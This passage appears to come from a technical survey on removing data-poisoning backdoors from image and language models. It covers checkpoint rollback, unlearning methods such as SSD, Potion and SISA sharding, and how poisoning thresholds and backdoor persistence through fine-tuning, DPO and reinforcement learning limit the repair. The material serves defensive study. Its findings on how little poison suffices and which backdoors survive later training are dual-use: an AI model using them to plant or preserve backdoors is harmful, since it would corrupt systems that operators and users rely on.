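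Checkpoints are much more useful when the poison arrived late and the operator can date it. Suppose a company trains a general model and then fine-tunes it on examples from contractors, one of whom planted a backdoor. The general model predates the contractors' data, so the company can return to it and repeat only the fine-tuning. The same applies to a model updated monthly, provided each update used only data delivered by that month. If the suspicious source first delivered data in September, the August checkpoint is a reasonable place to restart.

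The checkpoint should predate the source's first delivery, because a detector may have missed poison that came before the first flagged sample. Even then, an attacker who had previously used another account could have contaminated the August checkpoint. The operator also needs a record of the order in which training used the data, and without one should assume the checkpoint is unsafe. Many training algorithms keep a running average of past weight changes alongside the weights. That average has to come from the same checkpoint, since a later one would carry over some of the poison's influence.

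### What an incomplete list does to the result

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the poisoned data an operator has to find before a repair works. They poisoned 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (500 images each) and in PCam, a set of lymph-node scans labelled by whether they show cancer that has spread. As the trigger, they turned 0.3% of the pixels in each poisoned image white at the bottom right, and they labelled those images class zero. They then gave each repair method a random subset of the poisoned images, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

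They measured corrected accuracy, the share of triggered test images that the repaired model assigns to their true class. This is a stricter test than a low attack success rate (ASR), because a model that assigns triggered images to random classes has a low ASR but still misclassifies most of them.

A separate test used false labels without a trigger. The team relabelled half the cats in CIFAR-10 as dogs and half the dogs as cats, which altered 10% of the training data. In CIFAR-100 they did the same with maples and oaks, altering 1%. These labels imitate the errors of a careless or dishonest labelling service, and the test shows whether a repair that works on backdoors also works on other bad data.

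The benchmark compared retraining from scratch with four other repairs. Fine-tuning continues training every layer on the data left after removal. Scrub alternates between pushing the model away from its old answers on the flagged samples and reinforcing its answers on the rest. Bad Teacher trains the model to answer randomly on the flagged samples. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter far more to the flagged samples than to the training data as a whole.

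The table summarises the CIFAR results. The accuracy columns give the average change, in percentage points, on inputs the attack did not affect, with CIFAR-10 before CIFAR-100. The last column gives the average running time on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

| Repair | Backdoor test | False-label test | Accuracy change, backdoor test | Accuracy change, false-label test | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
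| Retraining from scratch | No gain until about 80% identified | Improves steadily as more is identified | +0.75 / +0.23 | +0.44 / −0.01 | 49.93 |
| Fine-tuning | Poor, below Scrub | Better than Scrub | +0.97 / +0.40 | +0.79 / +0.31 | 10.52 |
| Scrub | Poor with a partial list | Worse than fine-tuning | +0.69 / +0.09 | −3.27 / −0.06 | 16.86 |
| Bad Teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.29 / +0.02 | +0.23 / −0.04 | 33.19 |
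| SSD | Works from 10% identified | No gain at any fraction | −8.94 / −3.25 | −1.63 / −5.43 | 1.80 |

Retraining gave the best corrected accuracy of any method when all the harmful data had been identified. But on the backdoor test, it produced no improvement until the team had identified about 80% of the poisoned images. An operator who removed 350 of the 500 poisoned images and retrained for 50 minutes would still have had a model with the same backdoor.

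Removing 80% of the 500 poisoned images leaves 100, or 0.2% of the training set, which is evidently enough to plant the backdoor. Goel and colleagues saw similar results in the same benchmark when they poisoned only 100 images to begin with. The results differed in the false-label test because the model had no simple rule to learn. Each corrected label probably makes cats and dogs a little easier to tell apart, whereas a white patch in the corner is such an easy signal that the model can learn the whole rule from a few examples.

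SSD restored much of the corrected accuracy with only 50 of the 500 images, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by 8.94 points from 90.52%. On the false-label test, it did not improve on the original model. Goel and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly each weight was tied to the flagged samples. In the backdoored network, a few weights had importance ratios of around 800, far higher than the rest, so shrinking them disabled the trigger. In the network trained on false labels, the highest ratio was below 200. Confusion between two classes seems to be spread over many weights, and there was no small group to shrink.

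The SSD results also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the team tried up to 50 combinations of settings at each identified fraction and reported the best. The outcome depended heavily on the settings. The team chose them by giving equal weight to accuracy on validation images and the share of flagged samples whose classification changed. An operator can compute both without knowing the rest of the poison, but settings chosen this way may not repair the model well.

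On PCam, retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher again performed poorly until the team had identified most of the poison, while SSD again worked when the team had identified only a small part of it. Scrub did much better than it had on CIFAR. PCam has only two classes, so pushing the model away from a wrong answer pushes it towards the right one.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, ran the CIFAR backdoor test over a wider range of cases, with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the data poisoned and lists of flagged samples that covered anything from a single sample to all of the poison. On average, retraining corrected 40.68% of the poison and SSD corrected 83.41%. Retraining probably barely helped when the list was short and did as well as any other method when it was nearly complete, a difference the average doesn't show.

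The 80% threshold doesn't apply to every attack. In the tests of spectral signatures and Δ-Influence described earlier, retraining sometimes worked with less complete lists. Retraining fails if the remaining poison can still teach the model the rule, which depends on the trigger, the network and which samples the operator finds. Goel and colleagues assumed that the identified samples were a random selection, but real detectors find conspicuous samples first, and these may or may not be the ones that matter most to the attack. They also assumed that the list contained no clean samples, so their benchmark doesn't measure the damage from removing clean data by mistake.

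### Why retraining is no longer the right target

Research on unlearning usually treats retraining from scratch as the gold standard that faster methods should imitate. This makes sense for privacy, because people who ask a company to delete their data say which data they mean. The removal list is therefore complete by definition, and the remaining problem is the amount of computation retraining takes.

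A backdoor breaks this assumption. Let $P$ be the full set of poisoned samples, $D_u \subseteq P$ the ones the operator has found, and $\alpha = |D_u|/|P|$ the identified fraction. The operator wants the model $A(D \setminus P)$, but retraining produces $A(D \setminus D_u)$. The training data for that second model still contains

$$|P \setminus D_u| = (1-\alpha)\,|P|$$

poisoned samples. The two models come from the same data only when $\alpha = 1$. For any smaller value, a method that imitates retraining perfectly will also reproduce whatever backdoor the leftover samples create. Approximate unlearning may therefore look successful by the usual standard, because its output matches a retrained model, while failing at the task the operator cares about.

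When only some of the harmful samples have been flagged, a repair method has to treat them as evidence of a wider pattern. It could use them to find more poisoned samples, or to locate and remove the behaviour they have in common, as SSD tries to do. Goel and colleagues point out that this makes the problem statistical rather than computational, and that it may sometimes be impossible to solve. Results in learning theory suggest that a subtle manipulation of data with many dimensions cannot be identified from a few examples. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and even a complete list in the benchmark contained only 500 images.

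### Leftover poison in language models

Incomplete lists are especially likely with large language models, whose training data comes largely from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, which is high when the text is improbable. A rise of 50 indicated noticeable damage.

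Poisoning attacks with 100 documents failed, but attacks with 250 succeeded at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. By the end of training, the rise in perplexity exceeded 200. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

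Fine-tuning showed much the same pattern. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor that switched the answer from English to German reached an attack success rate above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

Souly and colleagues did not test removal, so what their results mean for an incomplete list is an inference. It is a fairly direct one, because retraining from scratch on partly cleaned data amounts to training for the first time on data with fewer poisoned documents. Suppose the attacker planted $m$ documents and the largest number that does no harm is $T$. Retraining should then remove the backdoor only if

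$$\alpha \geq 1 - \frac{T}{m}$$

If $T$ is 100, the operator has to find 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. Planting more documents therefore makes the attack harder to undo as well as more likely to succeed. $T$ will differ between attacks, and in the experiments it was somewhere between 100 and 250 for one simple behaviour. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, diluting the remaining ones with more clean text should not help much.

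Rolling back to a checkpoint has the same problem if the remaining training data still contains poison. Souly and colleagues took three checkpoints of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, from about a quarter, half and nearly all the way through its training. They trained each one on batches of entirely poisoned text, at the same step size. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches, so a large amount of earlier clean training did not protect the later checkpoints.

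Retraining such a model takes a large amount of computation, regardless of how many documents are on the removal list. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need roughly 14,000 hours, equivalent to 590 processors working for a day. With ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens, the computation grows a hundredfold, to about 1.4 million processor-hours. Removing 250 documents means repeating the entire training run, and if the first list turns out to be incomplete, each further round of removals means repeating it again.

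Training a small model on a sample of the cleaned data checks the list with less compute, but it can give false reassurance. If 250 poisoned documents remain among 260 billion tokens, a random sample of 12 billion tokens, about the right amount for a model with 600 million weights, will contain only about 12 of them. By the results above, 12 documents are far too few to plant the backdoor, so the small model would appear clean while the full model would still learn the backdoor.

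### Whether later training erases the backdoor

Language models usually go through several more training stages after pretraining, the initial stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that succeed at a task. Evidence conflicts on whether these later stages reliably erase backdoors. If they did, an operator could leave some poison in the pretraining data and rely on them to finish the repair.

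In several experiments, further training on clean data weakened backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the ASR of the language-switching backdoor fell slowly, at rates that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. In one run, five poisoned batches near the end of training left a backdoor that the remaining clean data weakened but did not remove. Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the ASR of a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning fell to near zero after 100,000 clean examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poison in 2% of the fine-tuning data gave an ASR above 90%. DPO on clean data then deactivated the backdoor in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, judging by a separate scoring model that rated the answers about equally harmful with and without the trigger.

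Souly and colleagues removed backdoors fastest by fine-tuning the models on examples that contradicted the planted behaviour, in this case German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo after 100 such examples, and almost to zero for Pythia after 2,000. An operator can write these examples only after learning what the backdoor does.

Other backdoors survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer through text commands, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data and none of the data used in later stages. They counted an attack as successful if the model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, which gives higher rates than a single attempt would. In their model with 4 billion weights, a backdoor triggered by text that could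 occur in a user's ordinary requests had an attack success rate of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

In these experiments, the backdoors survived better in larger models. After all the stages, the more successful backdoor had an ASR of 13.1% with 600 million weights, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Less poison weakened the attack sharply. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model's ASR was 1.4%, though this figure comes from a single training run. Since 2,500 documents is ten times the 250 that were enough for gibberish, how much leftover poison an operator can tolerate depends on the behaviour and on what training follows.

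Hu and colleagues also found that the ASR was low immediately after pretraining and rose during supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the low initial ASR to the model not yet having learned the conversation format used for later requests. An operator who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that appears after fine-tuning. By contrast, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning reduced the ASR more than any other stage, though some attacks remained after reinforcement learning.

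Results from ordinary backdoors may also not apply to an attacker who plans for later training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models on clean data over several rounds. Representative existing attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while an attack designed to last kept more than 99%.

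These studies used different models, behaviours and measures of success, so they cannot show how quickly backdoors fade in general. Removal was most reliable when training included clean examples close to the planted behaviour, and much of the evidence for erasure comes from attacks that were not designed to survive further training. Later training may weaken a backdoor that retraining has missed, but operators have no good reason to count on it. They should run the final test after the last training stage, on the same model they will deploy.

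### Splitting the training data in advance

An operator who prepares before an attack can retrain with much less computation. Bourtoule and colleagues propose a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The operator divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. To classify an input, the system combines the models' answers, in the simplest version by majority vote. Each sample can influence only the model trained on its own shard, so removing a sample requires retraining only that model.

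The operator divides each shard into slices, trains on the first, and adds the others one at a time, saving a checkpoint before each addition. If a removed sample was in the last of 50 slices, training can restart from the checkpoint saved just before that slice was added. Slicing requires extra storage, but it guarantees a checkpoint from before the removed sample was used in training, which is rare when the data is randomly ordered.

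The savings depend on how many shards contain poison. Suppose there are $S$ equal shards and $k$ poisoned samples, each placed in a shard at random. A given sample misses a particular shard with probability $1 - 1/S$, so all $k$ samples miss it with probability $(1 - 1/S)^k$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

$$E = S\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right)$$

With 20 shards, this becomes $20(1 - 0.95^k)$. The next table shows the result for different numbers of poisoned samples and the share of full training compute required, before any savings from slices.

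| Poisoned samples | Expected shards to retrain | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 14 | 10.2 | 51% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 500 | 20.0 | 100% |

Sharding therefore works well for occasional deletion requests but poorly for backdoors, which usually involve many samples. Bourtoule and colleagues report that sharding saves time only when there are fewer than about three requests per shard, or 60 requests for 20 shards. By the formula, 60 random samples would affect 19.1 of the 20 shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists the computation needed for simultaneous deletions in several shards among SISA's limitations. Slicing also helps less when many samples are poisoned. With 500 poisoned samples, each shard would hold about 25, and the earliest would probably be in one of the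 first few slices.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested unlearning with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two points. On ImageNet, a large and more difficult photograph collection, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among the model's top five answers) fell by 19.45 points. Each model had seen only a twentieth of the data, which was too little for a hard task. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but the operator then has to trust that network.

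For a single batch of 8, 18 or 39 random deletions, the formula predicts that sharding alone speeds up retraining by factors of 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2, respectively. Slicing probably accounts for much of the difference between these predictions and the measured speed-ups.

SISA produces the same kind of model as retraining every shard on the remaining data, so it also fails if the list of flagged data is incomplete. Bourtoule and colleagues designed it for privacy and explicitly excluded poisoning. If a deployed model was trained the ordinary way, the operator must retrain it in shards before SISA can help.

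The formula assumes random placement, but an operator can retrain far fewer shards by keeping each contributor's data together. Suppose one contributor supplied 50 poisoned samples. Random placement would spread them over about 18.5 of the 20 shards on average, but if all of that contributor's data is in one shard, the operator has to retrain only that shard. The operator can then also remove everything else the contributor supplied without retraining any other shard.

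An attacker with several accounts weakens the protection. If the operator assigns all of an account's samples to one random shard, $k$ in the formula counts malicious accounts instead of poisoned samples. Five accounts would affect about 4.5 shards however many samples they supplied, and 50 accounts would affect about 18.5. The scheme therefore works best where accounts are hard to create, for example when the contributors are companies or hospitals with signed contracts.

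Bourtoule and colleagues use the same idea for privacy by grouping people who are likely to request deletion. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) explains that this grouping reduces the number of both shards and slices to retrain. For poisoning, an operator would group new or unverified contributors and add their data last, so that removing one of them would only require restarting from a late checkpoint. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses the method to remove a whole class. Similar planning matters there because random placement would scatter a large class across every shard.

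Grouping also limits the harm before anyone notices the attack. If all the poison is in one shard, only one of 20 models learns the backdoor, and the other 19 can outvote it unless they are almost evenly split. But contributors' data differs, so a shard filled by a few large contributors may lack some classes, and its model will classify those classes poorly. An operator can reduce this problem by putting many small contributors in each shard and checking the balance of classes before training.

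## Unlearning poisoned samples without full retraining

Approximate unlearning avoids full retraining by changing the deployed model's weights. Some versions also work with an incomplete list of samples to remove, as Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) did in Goel and colleagues' benchmark.

Gradient ascent trains the model to get the flagged samples wrong, while SSD uses them to find the weights that respond to the trigger. Several methods for language models work out the trigger and then train the model to ignore it.

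### Raising the loss on the flagged samples

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training for the flagged samples. It raises their loss, which makes the model less likely to give the attacker's label. On its own this damages much of what the model has learned, so operators usually combine it with ordinary training on clean data. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, write the combined objective as

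$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_c}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x^t,y^*) \in D_p}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^t), y^*)\right]$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ the flagged samples, $x^t$ an input containing the trigger and $y^*$ the attacker's label. Each step takes a batch from each set, subtracts the loss on the flagged batch from the loss on the clean one, and updates the weights to reduce the difference.

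The loss on a poisoned sample is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's label. This loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so maximizing it has no natural end point. The operator has to decide when to stop, for example by watching accuracy on separate clean inputs, and too large a step can ruin the model before the next check.

Chapagain and colleagues also describe trigger shifting, in which the trigger stops producing the attacker's label and starts producing another wrong one. Suppose a news classifier sees a triggered article about world affairs and gives "Sports", the attacker's label, a probability of 0.97, "Business" 0.02, "World" 0.007 and "Science" 0.003. A step of gradient ascent lowers the score for "Sports" and raises every other score in proportion to its current probability, so "Business" gains almost three times as much as the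 correct label, "World". If "Business" comes second for most triggered articles, the trigger may end up producing "Business". The attack success rate (ASR) would then fall to nearly zero even though the model still misclassifies triggered articles.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, which Yige Li, Xixiang Lyu and colleagues published in 2021, combines gradient ascent with its own search for poisoned samples. It relies on networks learning a trigger faster than they learn ordinary classes, because the trigger is such a simple clue. In the isolation stage, the operator trains on all the data but pushes a sample's loss back up whenever it falls below a set floor. Most clean samples stay near the floor, while poisoned ones quickly drop below it again, so the operator isolates the small share of samples with the lowest loss. In the unlearning stage, the operator continues training normally on the other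 samples while raising the loss on the isolated ones.

The isolated set need not contain every poisoned sample, because raising the loss on some of them weakens the rule they all share. But the scheme begins with a new training run, so it is better suited to an operator who suspects a dataset than to one who has already deployed a model. It could also miss a backdoor that the network learns slowly, and it may isolate some very easy clean samples.

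### Shrinking the weights that respond to the trigger

SSD does no further training. It chooses which weights to shrink by comparing their importance to the flagged samples with their importance to the whole training set. The usual measure of importance is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. For a weight $\theta_i$ and a set of samples $S$, this amounts to the average squared gradient of the loss:

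$$I_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

The operator computes $I_i(D_u)$ on the flagged samples and $I_i(D)$ on the full training set. If the ratio of the first to the second is above a threshold $c$, SSD changes the weight to

$$\theta_i' = \min\left( \lambda \, \frac{I_i(D)}{I_i(D_u)}, \; 1 \right) \theta_i$$

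and otherwise leaves it alone. The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the selected weights shrink. Suppose a weight has an importance of 4 on the flagged samples and 0.02 on the training set, a ratio of 200. With $c = 50$ and $\lambda = 1$, SSD multiplies the weight by 0.005 and so almost removes it. A weight with a ratio of 30 stays the same.

The training set still contains the poison that the operator hasn't found, but this should do little to protect the trigger. Schoepf and colleagues point out that poison is such a small part of the data that it has only a slight influence on $I_i(D)$, which is averaged over the whole set. The leftover samples also can't teach the model the rule again, because no training follows.

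SSD's weakness is the damage it does to ordinary accuracy, which Schoepf and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in estimating importance. The ratio is very sensitive to small denominators. If a weight's true importance to the training data is 0.01 but the estimate is 0.0001, the ratio is a hundred times too large, and SSD may shrink a weight that the model needs. Their method, Potion, therefore uses an estimate that produces fewer extreme values. It measures how sensitive the length of the model's output is to each weight, averaged over $N$ samples:

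$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial \, \|f_\theta(x_k)\|_2}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

An earlier version of SSD used the squared length of the model's output, $\|f_\theta(x_k)\|_2^2$. Squaring adds a factor of $2\|f_\theta(x_k)\|_2$ to the derivative, so samples with large outputs count for more, which spreads the importance values further apart. Potion omits the square, and neither version needs labels.

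Potion also changes how the operator chooses the threshold $c$. A lower threshold alters more weights, which removes more of the trigger but eventually harms the model. The operator wants a threshold low enough to remove the trigger but not so low that it harms the model, and must choose it without knowing which other samples are poisoned. Accuracy on the remaining training data is a poor guide because some of its labels are false. If 450 undiscovered poisoned images are labelled "aeroplane" and the repaired model assigns most of them to their true classes, each of those correct predictions counts as an error.

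The trigger-neutralisation search instead tracks how often the model still gives the flagged samples the attacker's label. It starts with a threshold high enough to alter few weights, lowers it step by step, and stops when this rate falls below 20% of its original value. Pushing the rate to zero would be a mistake, because some of the poisoned images may really belong to the attacker's class. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of them would, and the model could mislabel those only if the repair had damaged it. Computing importance over the training data is slow, but the operator does it only once, so each new threshold is quick to try.

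The next table gives the averages over the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. "Corrected" is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class, relative to a model retrained without any of the poison. The last column gives the results when the operator had found only one poisoned image.

| Repair | Corrected | Change in clean accuracy, points | Corrected, one image found |
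|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 0.00 | 18.24% |
| Retraining without the flagged images | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% |
| SSD with the new search | 87.52% | −3.76 | 18.24% |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% |

The backdoored model already classified 18.24% of the triggered images correctly, so SSD had no effect with a single sample. Potion did much better, though its results with one sample varied widely (standard deviation of 14.61 points).

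Potion was also faster than retraining, taking 11.3 seconds on average on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, compared with 141.1 seconds. One run of SSD took 4.4 seconds, but running it separately with each of the benchmark's 50 settings would take longer than retraining.

These averages all come from the benchmark's white-patch trigger, which suits SSD because it probably depends on a small group of weights.

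### Results with a complete list

Unlearning can fail even with a complete list of the poisoned samples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned sample, and none removed the effects of all the attacks tested.

They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, for ten epochs on 25,000 film reviews to classify each as positive or negative. Poisoned samples made up between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data. Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training or fine-tuning, which meant ten epochs for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. They also tried budgets of 4%, 6% and 8%. They averaged the results over eight runs for images and five for text.

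Three of the methods (fine-tuning on the remaining data, Scrub and SSD) were also in Goel and colleagues' benchmark. Noisy gradient descent is fine-tuning with random noise added to each step. Two other methods changed only the last few layers, one by continuing to train them and the other by retraining them from random weights. The remaining two were gradient ascent alone and NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the poisoned samples with gradient descent on the rest of the data.

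A targeted attack on the image model used Witches' Brew, the clean-label method described earlier, to make the model misclassify particular test images. A backdoor in GPT-2 made it give the attacker's answer whenever a review contained a trigger word such as "Disney". An indiscriminate attack tried to lower the image model's accuracy on all inputs. A fourth kind of poison, random noise, did no noticeable harm but left a measurable trace.

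For the indiscriminate attack, the table shows the accuracy Pawelczyk and colleagues reported on ordinary test images after ten epochs of unlearning, for three amounts of poison.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Fine-tuning on the remaining data | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| Scrub | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Continuing to train the last layers | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
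| Retraining the last layers | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Noisy descent, NegGrad+ or gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Retraining reached 89.24% accuracy, and fine-tuning came within three points. The methods in the last row of the table left the model no better than random guessing among ten classes, even though the team searched for the best step size. Changing only the last layers made the model worse than leaving it unrepaired. Scrub recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the paper's statement that it "completely fails" on this attack seems too harsh.

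Success on one attack or model did not carry over to another. Fine-tuning kept accuracy high but typically failed to remove the targeted attack or the noise. Gradient ascent reduced both in the image model but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. Noisy descent reduced the traces of noise in a version of GPT-2 that chose between two labels, but failed to remove the backdoor from one that wrote its answer as text. Running noisy descent for more steps generally improved the unlearning, but it also lowered the language model's accuracy by about ten points.

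### Measuring what remains with random noise

The noise poison gives a way to check whether any influence remains, even when the model behaves normally. The tester adds a random pattern $\xi_z$ to each selected training input, keeps a copy of the pattern, and trains the model as usual. After unlearning, the tester takes the original input without the noise and computes $g_z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an image, this gives the direction in which small pixel changes would raise the loss fastest. The score compares that direction with the stored pattern:

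$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z \rangle}{\epsilon_p \, \|g_z\|_2}$$

where $\epsilon_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has never seen the pattern, the scores follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. In models trained on the patterns, the mean is above zero.

To turn this into a test, the tester computes the same scores for noise that was not used in training and sets a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. If no influence of the training noise remains in the model, 1% of the training noise's scores will also exceed the threshold. A larger share means that some influence remains. The test requires a single training run, whereas the most sensitive earlier tests require training hundreds of extra models for comparison.

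By this measure, none of the methods fully removed the poison, although most had appeared to perform well on a standard membership inference test based only on the loss. An auditor using only the standard test would have passed models that were still affected by the deleted data.

Those traces matter for privacy, but an operator repairing a backdoor can tolerate a faint statistical trace if the trigger no longer has any effect. *Position* (2026), which criticises loose use of the term "machine unlearning" in language-model research, values tests with real poisoning attacks because they check whether the induced behaviour has gone. The failures on the targeted attack and the GPT-2 backdoor are therefore more serious for an operator than the traces.

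### Why a small correction can fail

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that poison may move the weights much further than the same number of clean samples, so a method with a tenth of the training budget can't move them back far enough. They tested this with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on features from ResNet-18. For each dataset, they compared the weights learned with and without certain samples. Removing poison changed the weights much more than removing random clean images.

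Poison may also move the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects. Suppose a model has two weights, and the clean data determines the first but puts almost no constraint on the second. If poison has shifted the second weight, fine-tuning on clean data will leave it nearly unchanged however long it runs. In a linear regression test, the clean-data updates were nearly at right angles to the correction the model needed. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning has to use the poisoned samples themselves.

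Both tests used simple models with a single best solution, so they support the explanations but do not establish them for deep networks. The findings are consistent with the fine-tuning results, where general accuracy recovered but the model's behaviour on the targeted images did not. They also suggest why gradient ascent remains attractive despite its instability, since it does use the poisoned samples.

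The paper concludes that current methods offer "limited benefit over retraining". Potion's results don't contradict this, because the attacks were different. Witches' Brew alters images imperceptibly and targets particular test images, so the model may not have a small group of weights devoted to a patch. The paper's main results also include SSD only for the image model, on the targeted attack and the noise.

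Later work partly qualifies this conclusion. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation framework for unlearning, also assumed that the operator had identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on real triggered examples worked well on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, even against an attack built to resist removal. But ascent was unstable and could damage the model if it continued after removing the backdoor. When the trigger had to be reconstructed, ascent often greatly reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

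That paper's alternative uses a task vector, the difference between a model's weights before and after training on some task. The operator briefly trains the model on triggered examples, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. This restricts the repair to a direction linked to the backdoor, and the results were steadier than with gradient ascent. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) also avoids gradient ascent. Its method first reconstructs an unknown trigger and then trains the model towards better answers, with gains of 3.00% to 6.96% over an earlier method with the same reconstruction step. The operator still needs real triggered samples or a good reconstruction.

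### Training the model to ignore a known trigger

Once the trigger is known, the operator can show the model what to do when it appears. Souly and colleagues did this by fine-tuning on German questions with English answers. Chapagain and colleagues propose a more general form for text classifiers. Their method takes a clean text $x$, inserts the trigger to make $x^t$, and trains the model to treat the two alike. If $p$ and $q$ are the model's probabilities for the clean and triggered texts, the objective is

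$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1 \left[ \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \right] + \lambda_2 \left[ 1 - \cos(h(x), h(x^t)) \right] + \lambda_3 \, \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean texts. The KL divergence in the second is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, so the term addresses trigger shifting directly by penalising any change that the trigger causes, whichever label it favours. The third term penalises such changes in the model's internal representations $h$, and the last keeps the weights close to those of the original model, $\theta_0$.

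The experiments covered 45 settings, combining five models, three datasets and three attacks. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training texts outside the target class. One inserted rare words, another inserted a fixed phrase, and the third rewrote each text into an unusual sentence structure. The team used a clustering method to flag texts that were probably poisoned, then estimated the trigger from them. They then put triggers into all the test texts and compared the repaired model's accuracy with that of a model trained only on clean data. The new method came closer to the clean model's accuracy than the best alternative did in 30 of the 45 settings.

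The comparison looks less favourable by ASR, as the new method had a lower ASR than the chosen competitor in only 17 of the 45 settings in the results table. The worst failure was on Mistral, a language model with seven billion weights, when it classified news articles containing the sentence-structure trigger. After repair, the ASR was 69% and accuracy on triggered articles was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the clean model. The competitor did about as badly. The team didn't measure detection separately, so it is unclear whether a better estimate of the trigger would have helped.

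The repair didn't save training time either. The poisoned models trained for five epochs and the unlearning ran for ten, so an operator with a clean copy of the original model and a clean dataset could retrain faster. The method makes more sense when some poisoned samples remain undetected.

### Recovering an unknown trigger in a language model

Often the operator has seen a language model misbehave but doesn't know what triggers it. Searching for the trigger is hard because the number of possible phrases is enormous. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train the poisoned model to propose its own trigger.

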